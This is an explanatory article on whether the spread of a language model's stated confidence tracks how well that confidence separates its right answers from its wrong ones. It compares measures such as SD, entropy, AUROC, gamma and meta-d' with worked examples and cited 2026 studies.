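# Does the spread of a language model's stated confidence show how well it tells its right answers from its wrong ones?

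## What stated confidence is and why its spread is of interest

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question and also give a number for how likely that answer is to be correct. This number is the model's stated confidence, which much of the literature calls verbalised confidence. Its spread is how much the number varies across questions, and evaluators usually report it as a standard deviation (SD).

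Some evaluators treat a wide spread in stated confidence as a good sign, because they learn nothing from a model that gives 99 every time, while numbers that range from 40 to 100 might carry information. But spread is at best indirect evidence of discrimination, which is the tendency of the low numbers to fall on the wrong answers.

### How evaluators collect it

An evaluator asks the model a set of questions with known answers. For each question, the model is told to give an answer and its confidence in a fixed format, with the confidence typically a whole number from 0 to 100. Software then extracts both from the model's text, checks the answer against the key, and records whether it was right along with the stated confidence.

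Cacioli (2026), in *Domain-level metacognitive monitoring in frontier LLMs*, ran this procedure on 33 models from eight families in March and April 2026. Cacioli drew 1,500 questions, 250 from each of six broad domains, from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, from law to abstract algebra. Cacioli used a fixed prompt template to ask for the letter of the answer (A, B, C or D) and a confidence from 0 to 100, with no cue to reason step by step. Each question was asked in a new conversation, so earlier answers could not influence later ones, and at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks its most likely next piece of text. Some runs stopped early because the service was unstable, which left 47,151 observations.

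Other studies vary the wording. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024) compared 17 prompts, one of which offered five phrases from "very low" to "very high" that the researchers converted to 0.1, 0.3 and so on up to 0.9. Studies also vary when the model states its confidence, which can matter a great deal. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares confidence stated before and after solving a problem. It reports AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, which is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is no discrimination and 1 is perfect. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, AUROC was 0.500 before solving and 0.791 after. The gain was much smaller for factual recall.

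Models tend to use only a few values on a confidence scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that the three most frequent values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of responses on the standard 0–100 scale across six models and three datasets.

Extracting the stated confidence from a model's response can be difficult. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven small models, and ten of them followed the required format more than 96% of the time. The eleventh, Llama 3.2 1B, followed it 27.7% of the time, although a more lenient parser raised the share of responses with a usable confidence to 71.6%. Shen left responses with no recoverable confidence out of the calibration figures. Filling in a default value for them would have added confidence numbers that the model never gave.

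Developers can also measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to each piece of text, or by asking the same question many times and checking how often the answers agree. According to Burleigh's *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), many developers ask the model for a number instead because Anthropic's interface does not expose those probabilities, OpenAI disables them for its reasoning models, and repeated sampling multiplies the cost. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than confidence from the same models' answer probabilities, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.68 compared with 0.62 to 0.80 on two question sets.

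### What the numbers are for

People ask for confidence because they want to act on it. The simplest way is to have the system show an answer only if its confidence reaches some cut point, and otherwise decline to answer. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated this for a model with a 25% error rate and mediocre discrimination (an AUROC of 0.71). That AUROC is near the bottom of the 0.70 to 0.85 range they found in published work on factual questions, which covered several kinds of confidence signal, not only stated confidence. Getting errors down to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only from 0.95 upwards.

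A second use is routing, in which a cheap model answers every question and those on which it gives low confidence go to a stronger, more expensive one. Burleigh, of the education non-profit Khan Academy, tried this for judging whether a student's conversation about a maths problem met a marking criterion. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the small model and Claude Opus 4.6 the large one, and a confidence cut-off of 0.77 sent 7% of decisions to the large model. Agreement with human markers (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance) was 0.802, against 0.819 for the large model alone, and the cost was 76% lower. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the same rule to mathematics questions. It attributes the savings from its training method to lower confidence on incorrect answers, which lets the model that answers first keep more of its correct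 answers instead of passing them on.

The stronger party can also be a person. Shen studied models small enough to run on a laptop, where the operator mainly needs to know when the model should hand over to a human. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) write in *Metacognition in LLMs* that a system that lacks key information about a patient should direct the case to a clinician. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), confidence helps to decide which claims in a text somebody checks before a reader sees them.

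All of these systems compare a number with a cutoff, so their usefulness depends on which answers fall below it. If right answers are as likely as wrong ones to get low confidence, the human reviewer receives what amounts to a random sample. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) therefore evaluates how well answers are withheld using measures that depend only on how confidence ranks the questions.

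A model can be highly accurate even though its stated confidence barely separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In Shen's tests, Gemma 3 12B got 89.2% of a set of grade-school science questions right, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.509. An operator who sent its least confident answers to a human would have caught barely more errors than by choosing answers at random. Shen also looked for confidence cutoffs that would guarantee, with 95% statistical confidence, an error rate of at most 20% among the answers the model kept. Only three of 22 combinations of model and task had such a cutoff, and none had one for a limit of 10%.

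### Why calibration is not enough

Much of the work on stated confidence concerns calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. A calibrated model may still be unable to flag its own errors.

A model that answers 1,000 questions, gets 800 right, and states a confidence of 80 every time is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of its answers at that confidence are correct. But its confidence cannot separate the right answers from the wrong ones, because a cut point of 80 or below accepts all 200 errors, and a cut point above 80 rejects all 800 correct answers as well as the errors.

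A second model has the same accuracy, but it gives 90 on 750 questions and gets 675 of them right, and gives 50 on the other 250 and gets 125 right. This model is perfectly calibrated too, yet an operator who sends the 250 low-confidence answers to a human will catch 125 of the 200 errors by reviewing a quarter of the output.

A model can also discriminate without being calibrated. A model with 80% accuracy that gave 60 to every right answer and 40 to every wrong one would separate them perfectly, but both numbers would be badly off. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) makes the same point with two answers, one right and one wrong, and calls the two properties "logically independent". Discrimination can be poor in practice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports datasets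 on which a model's confidence looked much the same whether its answer was right or wrong.

The two failures also differ in how easy they are to repair. With a few hundred graded answers, an evaluator can learn a conversion table, in which a stated 95 might become 70. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), such a conversion cut the calibration error of stated confidence (roughly, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.16–0.27 to at most 0.032. The AUROC of the same confidence was between 0.53 and 0.60, and recalibration did not fix that. Shen proves that the AUROC stays the same under any conversion that always turns a higher stated number into a higher converted number.

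### Two claims about spread

So neither accuracy nor calibration shows whether a model's stated confidence helps catch its errors. Spread might, because in the example above only the model whose confidence helps has any spread.

Yang and colleagues put forward a version of this idea in December 2024, testing it on models of that period such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. They had noticed that a method that always returned the model's overall accuracy would be perfectly calibrated "but barely informative". So they added a criterion called informativeness, which they defined as the diversity of the confidence scores and measured by the number of distinct values and by the variance (the square of the SD). They thought it reasonable to encourage diverse scores because models make mistakes and no method can predict the correctness of every response. In an appendix to the current version of their paper,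 they also justify variance using the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast error, on the assumption that calibration is perfect. They acknowledged that the effectiveness of their new measures was debatable.

The constant score shows that zero spread is bad. To conclude that more spread is better, we would also need to know that the spread is related to correctness. Neither the variance nor the number of distinct values tests this, since both are calculated from the confidence numbers alone.

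Cacioli made the second claim in April 2026, in the first version of the 33-model study. The claim is that SD is "sometimes used as a quick proxy for monitoring quality" (that is, discrimination), on the assumption that a model that really assesses its own answers must express a range of confidence levels. Cacioli judged SD "necessary but not sufficient". The first version illustrated "not sufficient" with one model's result, which Cacioli withdrew in the second version as an artefact of data processing.

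Cacioli cites nobody who uses SD this way, and it is hard to say how common the practice is in its pure form, but milder forms are easy to find. Burleigh reports the number of distinct confidence values and their variance alongside the AUROC, and observes that routing worked for the two small models "with meaningful confidence variance" and fell short for the third. Burleigh also concedes that data from three models cannot separate spread from discrimination. Another paper by Cacioli, *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), treats saturation, where nearly all answers get the same very high confidence, as grounds for declaring the confidence data invalid. It also remarks that most calibration research simply assumes that confidence spans the scale and varies with correctness.

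Spread is an attractive proxy for discrimination mostly because it can be measured without an answer key. Answer keys take a lot of work to make. Burleigh needed 6,300 expert ratings, three for each of 2,100 marking decisions. Even then the experts split on 213 decisions, and on those the AUROC of Claude Haiku's confidence was 0.620, against 0.876 where they agreed. Part of that drop may reflect the key more than the model, because a two-to-one vote is an unreliable standard of correctness. Existing keys also have faults. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* reports that incomplete or disputed reference answers materially distorted its calibration estimates. Shen found that in one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose the first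 option would have scored 100%. Yang and colleagues point out that correctness is hard to define for open-ended requests, such as writing a story.

The problem is worse for accurate models, because measuring discrimination requires wrong answers as well as right ones. A model that is right 95% of the time makes only about a dozen errors in 250 questions. About a third of Cacioli's estimates for single domains had 95% confidence intervals wider than 0.25 on the AUROC scale, mostly for highly accurate models.

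A company that runs a model can compute the standard deviation (SD) of the model's stated confidence from its logs, separately for each topic or customer, even when nobody knows the right answers. But without those answers, nobody can check whether the SD tracks discrimination, meaning how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The case for relying on the SD therefore has to come from mathematics or from test sets where both quantities can be measured.

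## How spread and discrimination are measured

To check whether spread tracks discrimination, an evaluator has to choose a measure of each, and the choice can change the result.

### Spread across questions, not across repeats

Spread across questions is different from how much a model varies when researchers ask it the same question repeatedly, though the two are easy to confuse.

Repeating a question can show how much a model's answer varies. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) asked each question ten times at temperature 1, a setting at which the model picks its words partly at random. They recorded the share of the ten answers that agreed with the most common one. If the most common answer appears six times out of ten, the consistency score is 0.6, whatever confidence the model states.

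The stated number can vary across repeats too. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had the model Qwen3-32B classify each text four times and averaged the four confidence numbers. The five most common values made up 92% of single reports but 45% of averages, presumably because an average of round numbers often falls between round numbers. So averaged confidence can look more varied than single reports from the same model.

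If an evaluator runs each question once at a temperature above 0, the variance of the reported confidences is the variance between the questions' average confidences plus the average variance within a question. Suppose a model's confidence averages 85 on every question, but each report lands 5 points above or below that at random. A single run over many questions gives an SD of 5, even though none of that spread comes from differences between questions. At temperature 0, which Cacioli used for the 33-model study, nearly all of the randomness within a question disappears, so the SD reflects differences between questions.

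### Measures of spread

Take a model that answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and only ever states a confidence of 90 or 60:

| | Confidence 90 | Confidence 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

Its mean confidence is 84.6. The usual measures of spread come out as follows:

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
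| Variance | Average squared distance from the mean | 132.8 |
| SD | Square root of the variance | 11.5 |
| Distinct values | Number of different values that occur | 2 |
| Entropy | −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers at each value | 0.68 bits |
| Top-three share | Share of answers at the three most common values | 100% |
| Ceiling share | Share of answers at or above a stated cut-off | 82% (cut-off 90), 0% (cut-off 95) |
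| Central 90% range | 95th percentile minus 5th percentile | 30 points |

The SD is in the units of the confidence scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, which Yang and colleagues use, the same answers have an SD of 0.115 and a variance of 0.0133, so readers need to check the scale before comparing two papers. Some software also divides by 99 instead of 100 when it averages the squared distances, which makes the SD 11.6 on the scale from 0 to 100.

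The SD is calculated from squared distances from the mean, so a few outliers can make it fairly large. A model that states 90 for 98 of its 100 answers and 0 for the other two has an SD of 12.6. That is higher than the example model's 11.5, even though this model almost always states 90.

The number of distinct confidence values counts a value that occurs once the same as one that occurs 500 times, and it tends to grow as the evaluator asks more questions. It can also grow for reasons unrelated to the model's judgement. Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini to report better confidence, and in one version they added random noise of up to 0.05 in either direction to the target numbers. On trivia questions, the model trained with noise used 81 distinct values and the one trained without it used 12. Averaged over their tests, the AUROC was 0.76 with noise and 0.77 without.

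Entropy avoids this problem by weighting each value by how often it occurs. It is the average information, in bits, gained by learning which value the model gave. Dai and Wang use it, and note that a model that used all 101 values of the 0–100 scale equally often would reach 6.66 bits. In the example, the confidence values of 90 contribute 0.82 × 0.286 bits and those of 60 contribute 0.18 × 2.474, for a total of 0.68. But entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the values are. If the model said 89 wherever it now says 60, its entropy would still be 0.68 bits, while its SD would fall from 11.5 to 0.4.

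The top-three share has the same limitation, and it is always 100% for a model that uses three or fewer values. Merdjanovska and colleagues use the top-five share in the same way.

Ceiling share focuses on the part of the scale where models put most of their answers. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026), for instance, reports it with a cut-off of 90. The result depends heavily on the cut-off. Raising it from 90 to 95 lowers the example model's share from 82% to 0%. Ceiling share also does not show how the remaining answers are distributed. The example model's 18 lower answers could all be at 60 or range from 0 to 89.

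Dai and Wang use the central 90% range, expressed as a percentage of the available scale, so that isolated outliers have little effect. This is sensible if the outliers are noise, but less so if the model gives low confidence rarely and for good reason. If the example model gave 60 to only four answers out of 100, its central range would be zero even if all four were errors, while its SD would be 5.9.

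Randomly shuffling the 100 confidence numbers among the 100 answers would leave every figure in the table above the same, but it would change the measures of discrimination.

### AUROC, pair by pair

The AUROC comes from comparing every right answer with every wrong one. The example has 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs. A pair counts as one point if the right answer has the higher confidence, half a point if the two are tied, and zero otherwise.

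| Confidence in right answer | Confidence in wrong answer | Number of pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 72 × 10 = 720 | 720 |
| 90 | 90 | 72 × 10 = 720 | 360 |
| 60 | 60 | 8 × 10 = 80 | 40 |
| 60 | 90 | 8 × 10 = 80 | 0 |
| | | 1,600 | 1,120 |

The AUROC is 1,120 / 1,600 = 0.70. It depends only on the order of the stated confidences, so it would be the same if they were 51 and 50 instead of 90 and 60.

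Half of the pairs in the example are ties, so the result would be 0.45 if ties counted for nothing and 0.95 if they counted as a full point. Half credit is the natural choice because it gives 0.5 to a model that always states the same confidence. It also matches the average result of breaking ties by coin toss.

Papers do not always state how they count ties. Steyvers and colleagues define the AUROC as the number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, divided by the number of all pairs, and do not mention ties. Taken literally, this gives 0 for a model whose confidence is always 90. They probably gave ties half credit in practice, because GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC before training was 0.52 and 0.53 on two of the test sets, even though its confidence clustered at values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, which produces many ties.

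Psychologists who study memory often use a related measure, the Goodman–Kruskal gamma, which leaves out ties. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the sum of the two. In the example, gamma is (720 − 80) / (720 + 80) = 0.80, on a scale where 0 means no relationship. Gamma can greatly overstate how well a model tells right answers from wrong ones if the model hardly varies its confidence. Suppose the model stated 100 for 99 of its answers and 60 for the other, which was one of its 20 errors. Gamma would be a perfect 1, because no untied pair is in the wrong order, while the AUROC would be 0.525.

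AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic" because the same number is the area under a curve of that name. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain how psychologists draw the curve from people's confidence ratings. They take each confidence level as a cut point and plot the share of right answers that count as high-confidence against the share of wrong answers that do. The example has one useful cut point, 90, at which 0.9 of the right answers and 0.5 of the wrong ones count as high-confidence. Straight lines from the corner (0, 0) through that point to the corner (1, 1) enclose an area of 0.70. Using straight lines has the same effect as giving ties half credit, whereas a staircase drawn beneath them would enclose only 0.45.

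The area under a curve does not show how many cut points an operator can choose from when deciding which answers to reject. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values on SST-2, a set of sentences to classify as positive or negative. An operator could get 97.9% accuracy on the remaining classifications by rejecting 23.6% of them all. The next cut point rejected 39.7%, so an operator who needed 98% accuracy had to reject that many.

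They also show that ties can distort the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy on the remaining answers against the share rejected. In the example, rejecting the 18 answers at 60 raises accuracy from 80% to 87.8% (72 out of 82). No cut point can raise it further, because all the remaining answers are at 90. But by convention the curve ends at 100% accuracy when everything has been rejected, so drawing a straight line to that end point adds accuracy gains that no cut point can produce. The area is 0.92 with straight lines and 0.86 with a staircase.

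The difference can be larger for real methods. Scoring confidence by agreement between four samples ranked first of five methods when the curve's points were joined by straight lines (0.808), and last when they were joined by a staircase (0.683). There is therefore good reason to use a staircase for accuracy-rejection curves. Merdjanovska and colleagues call it the default for AUROC too, but AUROC requires straight lines to give ties half credit.

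### The gap in means and the correlation

A simpler measure of discrimination is the gap in mean confidence between right and wrong answers. The example model's mean confidence is (72 × 90 + 8 × 60) / 80 = 87 on right answers and (10 × 90 + 10 × 60) / 20 = 75 on wrong ones, a gap of 12 points. Some psychologists use "discrimination" to mean only this gap, as *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* does, so two papers can use the word for different calculations.

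The gap depends on how widely the model uses the scale. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who states 100 for every correct response and 99 for every incorrect one. The separation is perfect, so the AUROC is 1, but the gap is only one point. If the example model said 80 and 20 instead of 90 and 60, its gap would double to 24 points and its SD to 23, but its AUROC would still be 0.70.

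The gap is therefore a poor test of whether spread is related to discrimination. Stretching the confidence scores over a wider range raises both the gap and the SD, so the two can rise together across models even if no model is better than another at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

The correlation r removes the effect of stretching. The evaluator codes right answers as 1 and wrong ones as 0, and calculates the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between that code and confidence. If a is the accuracy as a fraction, the result always equals

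r = gap × √(a(1 − a)) / SD.

In the example, r = 12 × 0.4 / 11.5 = 0.42. When confidence has only two levels, statisticians also call r the phi coefficient.

But r also depends on the share of answers that are right. Suppose the model had 95% accuracy and still gave 90 to nine tenths of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. The gap would still be 12 and the AUROC 0.70, but r would drop from 0.42 to 0.27. An evaluator who compared the two models by r would think the more accurate one was worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

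Fleming and Lau add that both phi and gamma can change with a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings, while the AUROC in theory does not. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Rahnev's *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (2025) compared 17 measures on six large datasets of human decisions. It found that this tendency affected the measures only weakly, while task performance often affected them strongly.

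### Error rates at a cut point

Operators act on whether a model's stated confidence is above or below a cutoff, so counting the mistakes at a cutoff is a natural measure. Cacioli uses two rates, L and Fp, named after scales that detect untrustworthy response patterns in a personality questionnaire.

- L is the rate of high confidence on errors, meaning wrong answers at or above the cut point divided by all wrong answers. At a cut point of 90 the example gives 10 / 20 = 0.5.
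- Fp is the rate of low confidence on correct answers, meaning right answers below the cut point divided by all right answers. The example gives 8 / 80 = 0.1.

Subtracting both from 1 gives Youden's J, which is 0.4 in the example. If the confidence has only two levels, the AUROC is (1 + J) / 2, which again gives 0.70.

Keeping L and Fp separate shows what is wrong with an uninformative model. A model that treats every answer as high-confidence has L = 1 and Fp = 0, so the operator catches no errors. One that treats every answer as low-confidence has L = 0 and Fp = 1, so the operator throws away every correct answer. Both have an AUROC of 0.5 on the two-level signal, so AUROC alone can't distinguish them.

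L is a share of the wrong answers and Fp is a share of the right ones, so neither depends directly on accuracy. But an accurate model makes few errors, so its L can be very imprecise.

Both rates depend heavily on the cut point. With a cut point of 50, all 100 of the example model's answers would count as high, giving L = 1 and Fp = 0. At 95, none would, giving L = 0 and Fp = 1. The model's confidence is the same in all three cases, but only a cut point above 60 and no higher than 90 divides its answers into high and low.

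Cacioli also found, across models, that the result depends on the cut point. The study classes a model's confidence as invalid if, among other conditions, it has an L of at least 0.95 or an Fp of at least 0.5, with some allowance for sampling error. On the MMLU answers of 33 models, 24 were invalid with a cut point of 50, because almost all their stated confidence was above 50. With cut points between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 of the 33 were valid.

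Choosing the cut point separately for each model does not solve this. An earlier draft of Cacioli's paper split each model's answers at that model's median confidence, and the result depended on whether answers exactly at the median counted as high or low. Counting them as low changed the result from 31 of 33 models valid to 28 of 33 invalid. Cacioli now recommends fixing one cut point in advance, preferably the one the deployed system will use, and reporting the AUROC separately.

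### How accuracy and ties affect the AUROC

The AUROC does not mechanically depend on the share of right answers, as the comparison with r showed, but it still tends to vary with how well the model does the task. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a person who guesses between two options. Half of the guesses are right by luck, and even a person with perfect insight could not tell which.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, makes this precise. In its standard model, a person deciding between two options receives a noisy number as evidence, with positive values favouring one option and negative values the other. The person chooses by the number's sign and bases their confidence on its distance from zero. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") describes the quality of the evidence. It is the distance between the average evidence when one option is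 correct and the average when the other is correct, in standard deviations of the noise.

In this model, a person who favours neither option is right 69% of the time when d′ is 1 and 84% of the time when d′ is 2. If their stated confidence also reflects the strength of the evidence exactly, the AUROC is 0.66 at the lower accuracy and 0.80 at the higher. This difference comes entirely from the task, because the person uses all the available evidence in both cases.

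Ties in reported confidence can hide this good use of evidence. If the person with 84% accuracy could report only two levels of confidence, their AUROC would be at most 0.73. If 90% of their reports were at the upper level, it would be 0.61. So a low AUROC can mean that a model has little information about its errors, or that it has the information but loses most of it by giving nearly every answer the same confidence.

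Servajean and Servajean looked for the effect of accuracy in language models. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three two-choice tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative, and asked for confidence on a five-point scale. Each combination of model and task had 10,000 or 20,000 trials. The AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9 across the nine combinations.

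The link may be much weaker for other kinds of question. Guessing gets half the answers right when there are two options and a quarter when there are four, but hardly any when the question is open-ended. A model that answers few open-ended questions correctly might still state higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, tested four small open models on trivia questions. The least accurate model, with 48% right, had the highest AUROC at 0.85, and the most accurate, with 63% right, had the lowest at 0.76. The study tested very few models and took confidence from their word probabilities instead of asking them for a number, but its results are a reason not to assume that higher accuracy always brings a higher AUROC.

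The simplest precaution is to compare AUROCs when accuracy is nearly equal. Steyvers and colleagues could do this because their training changed how GPT-4.1-mini stated its confidence but barely changed its accuracy. Different models rarely have such similar accuracy, and each model's AUROC also depends on a different set of errors.

### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Meta-d′ is meant to account for accuracy directly. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings the evaluator recorded. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by the actual d′. It is 1 if confidence reflects all the evidence behind the choice, and lower if it reflects only some of that evidence.

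The actual d′ is calculated from the choices alone. Call the two options A and B. The evaluator takes the share of A questions to which the language model answers A and the share of B questions to which it wrongly answers A, converts each share to a position on the normal curve (z), and subtracts the second from the first. With shares of 84% and 16%, z is about 1 and −1, so d′ is about 2. Meta-d′ is the value of d′ under which the signal detection model makes the observed pattern of confidence ratings most likely, given the language model's actual preference for one option over the other. Suppose a language model with a d′ of 2 gave ratings that separated its right answers from its wrong ones only as well as an ideal one with a d′ of 1 would. Its meta-d′ would be 1 and its M-ratio 0.5.

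Adjusting for d′ can reverse a comparison. In the tests by Servajean and Servajean, Mistral had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC when classifying sentences as spoken or written than DeepSeek had when classifying sentences as positive or negative. The AUROC is more useful to an operator who wants to catch errors, because it measures how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The M-ratio is better for judging whether a model could do more with the information it has.

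The adjustment relies on assumptions about the evidence, usually that the noise is normally distributed with the same SD for both options. Servajean and Servajean also cite recent work that casts doubt on whether the M-ratio is independent of accuracy and of a general preference for high confidence. Fleming and Lau point out that the M-ratio, because it is a ratio, can take extreme values when d′ is small.

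A more basic limit is that meta-d′ requires a choice between two options, whereas most tests of stated confidence use questions with four options or none. Meta-d′ cannot be computed for the 100-answer example because the table does not record which options the model chose between.

Researchers have sometimes filled the gap by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two options. Cacioli did so in an earlier version of the trivia study and has since withdrawn the results. d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 for any model. The ratio still differed slightly between the four models, and ranking them by it gave almost the same order as ranking them by the spread of confidence on wrong answers relative to right ones (rank correlation 0.95).

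Dai and Wang's results need care for a similar reason. They report meta-d′ and M-ratios for models on MMLU and two other tests, but their formula for meta-d′ is z of the share of right answers that had high confidence minus z of the share of wrong answers that did. Fleming and Lau call this "type 2 d′" and advise against it because it assumes that the evidence for right and wrong answers follows two normal curves of equal width, which is false in the standard model. Dai and Wang's formula for d′ itself also uses both confidence and correctness, so their M-ratio does not compare confidence with a separate measure of ability.

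In the example, type 2 d′ at a cut point of 90 is z(0.9) − z(0.5) = 1.28. It becomes infinite if all the right answers or none of the wrong ones have high confidence, so Dai and Wang add 0.5 to every cell of the table. They also count confidence as high only if it is above the threshold, which is 0.9 or 0.95. With a threshold of 0.9, none of the example's answers would count as high, and the added halves would produce a value of −0.52, as though the model were more confident when wrong. Counting 90 itself as high gives 1.25. Two of their six main models gave 90 more often than any other value, so how they treat 90 could considerably affect their type 2 d′ results, though not their AUROC figures.

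Cacioli replaces the M-ratio with the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes, measuring uncertainty as entropy. This measure does not require two options or normal curves. In the example, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right is 0.72 bits, and learning the model's confidence removes 0.10 bits, or about 15%. The figure tends to be too high in small samples because chance patterns are counted as information. Cacioli corrects for this by shuffling the confidence numbers 2,000 times and subtracting the information that appears in the shuffled data.

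## Whether discrimination needs spread, and whether spread guarantees it

Both parts of Cacioli's claim that the SD is "necessary but not sufficient" for discrimination can be tested with arithmetic, without data from real models. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), the revised version of the 33-model study, Cacioli withdrew the only real example of wide spread without discrimination, so the argument can't rely on it.

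Take four imaginary models that each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. They differ only in the confidence they state:

| Stated confidence | SD | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90 on every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| 91 on every right answer, 90 on every wrong one | 0.4 | 1 |
| 90 or 10, by the flip of a coin | 40 | 0.5 on average |
| 10 on every right answer, 90 on every wrong one | 32 | 0 |

None of the four is calibrated, which matters because calibration would tie spread to discrimination.

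### Two values are enough, even one point apart

Discrimination requires some spread. A model that always states a confidence of 90 has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie. Any other AUROC requires at least two different confidence values, and therefore an SD above zero.

*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) reports tests of nine models on three sets of two-way classification questions. GPT-5-nano gave a single confidence level on each set, yet its PR-AUC was 0.81 to 0.83. This doesn't show discrimination without spread, because the paper uses PR-AUC to measure how well a score separates positive cases from negative ones, not right answers from wrong ones. These PR-AUC values may not reflect any ranking at all. If the precision-recall curve is just a straight line between its two end points, the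 area under it is halfway between 1 and the share of positive cases. That share was 62–66%, which gives 0.81 to 0.83.

Discrimination needs very little spread. The model that states 91 when right and 90 when wrong has an SD of 1 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, and its AUROC is a perfect 1. On a scale with decimals, it could state 90.1 and 90, and the SD would be 0.04. Any SD above zero can be enough. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, made the same point about people who forecast events. A forecaster who gives one fixed number for events that happen and another for events that don't discriminates perfectly, however close the two numbers are.

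Real models are unlikely to separate right answers from wrong ones by a single point, since they mostly use a few round numbers. A model that only used multiples of five could state 95 for right answers and 90 for wrong ones, and the SD would still be only 2. Rounding can also destroy discrimination that depends on small differences. If the software rounded 91 and 90 to the nearest ten, both would become 90 and the AUROC would drop from 1 to 0.5.

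A low SD limits the gap in mean confidence between right and wrong answers. At accuracy a, the gap is at most SD / √(a(1 − a)), which is 2.5 times the SD at 80% accuracy and 4.6 times at 95%. So a model with 80% accuracy and an SD of 2 points has a gap of at most 5 points. Someone reading the numbers one at a time might not notice a gap that small, but a program that compares each number with a cutoff will detect it.

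### Wide spread can be noise, or point the wrong way

The coin-flipping model's stated confidence has an SD of 40, out of a maximum of 50 on a 0–100 scale. A model with the same accuracy that stated 100 on every right answer and 0 on every wrong one would also have an SD of 40. At this accuracy, then, the SD doesn't distinguish a model that judges its own answers perfectly from one that flips a coin.

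The AUROC can show that the coin-flipper doesn't discriminate, although not perfectly in a small test. With 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, luck moves the coin-flipper's AUROC about 0.06 away from 0.5 in a typical run, and about one run in twenty lands outside the range from 0.38 to 0.62. An evaluator with only 20 errors could easily mistake this noise for modest discrimination.

The model that states 10 when right and 90 when wrong separates its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly, but in reverse. An operator who knew this could subtract every number from 100 and get an AUROC of 1. The SD would still be 32, so it doesn't show whether higher confidence goes with right answers or wrong ones.

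A model's stated confidence can be higher on its wrong answers than on its right ones. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models that can read images, asking whether brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. The scans were 1,206 image slices from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 from healthy volunteers. One model, Gemma-4-12B, stated a mean confidence of about 97 when it answered yes and about 90 when it answered no, and these means were almost the same whether the answer was right or wrong. On the healthy volunteers' slices every yes was an error, so confidence was higher on wrong answers, with a correlation of −0.82 between confidence and correctness. On the patients' slices a yes was right more often than a no, and the correlation was positive.

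The sign of the correlation differed between the two groups for all eight models, though some correlations were close to zero. An operator who tested Gemma-4-12B on healthy volunteers and reversed its confidence scale would therefore have made its confidence scores worse for patients.

The SD can change greatly while the AUROC stays the same, because the SD depends on the distances between the confidence numbers and the AUROC depends only on their order. In the earlier 100-answer example, changing every 90 to 100 and every 60 to 0 would raise the SD from 11.5 to 38.4, while changing them to 100 and 99 would lower it to 0.38. The AUROC would stay at 0.70 in both cases.

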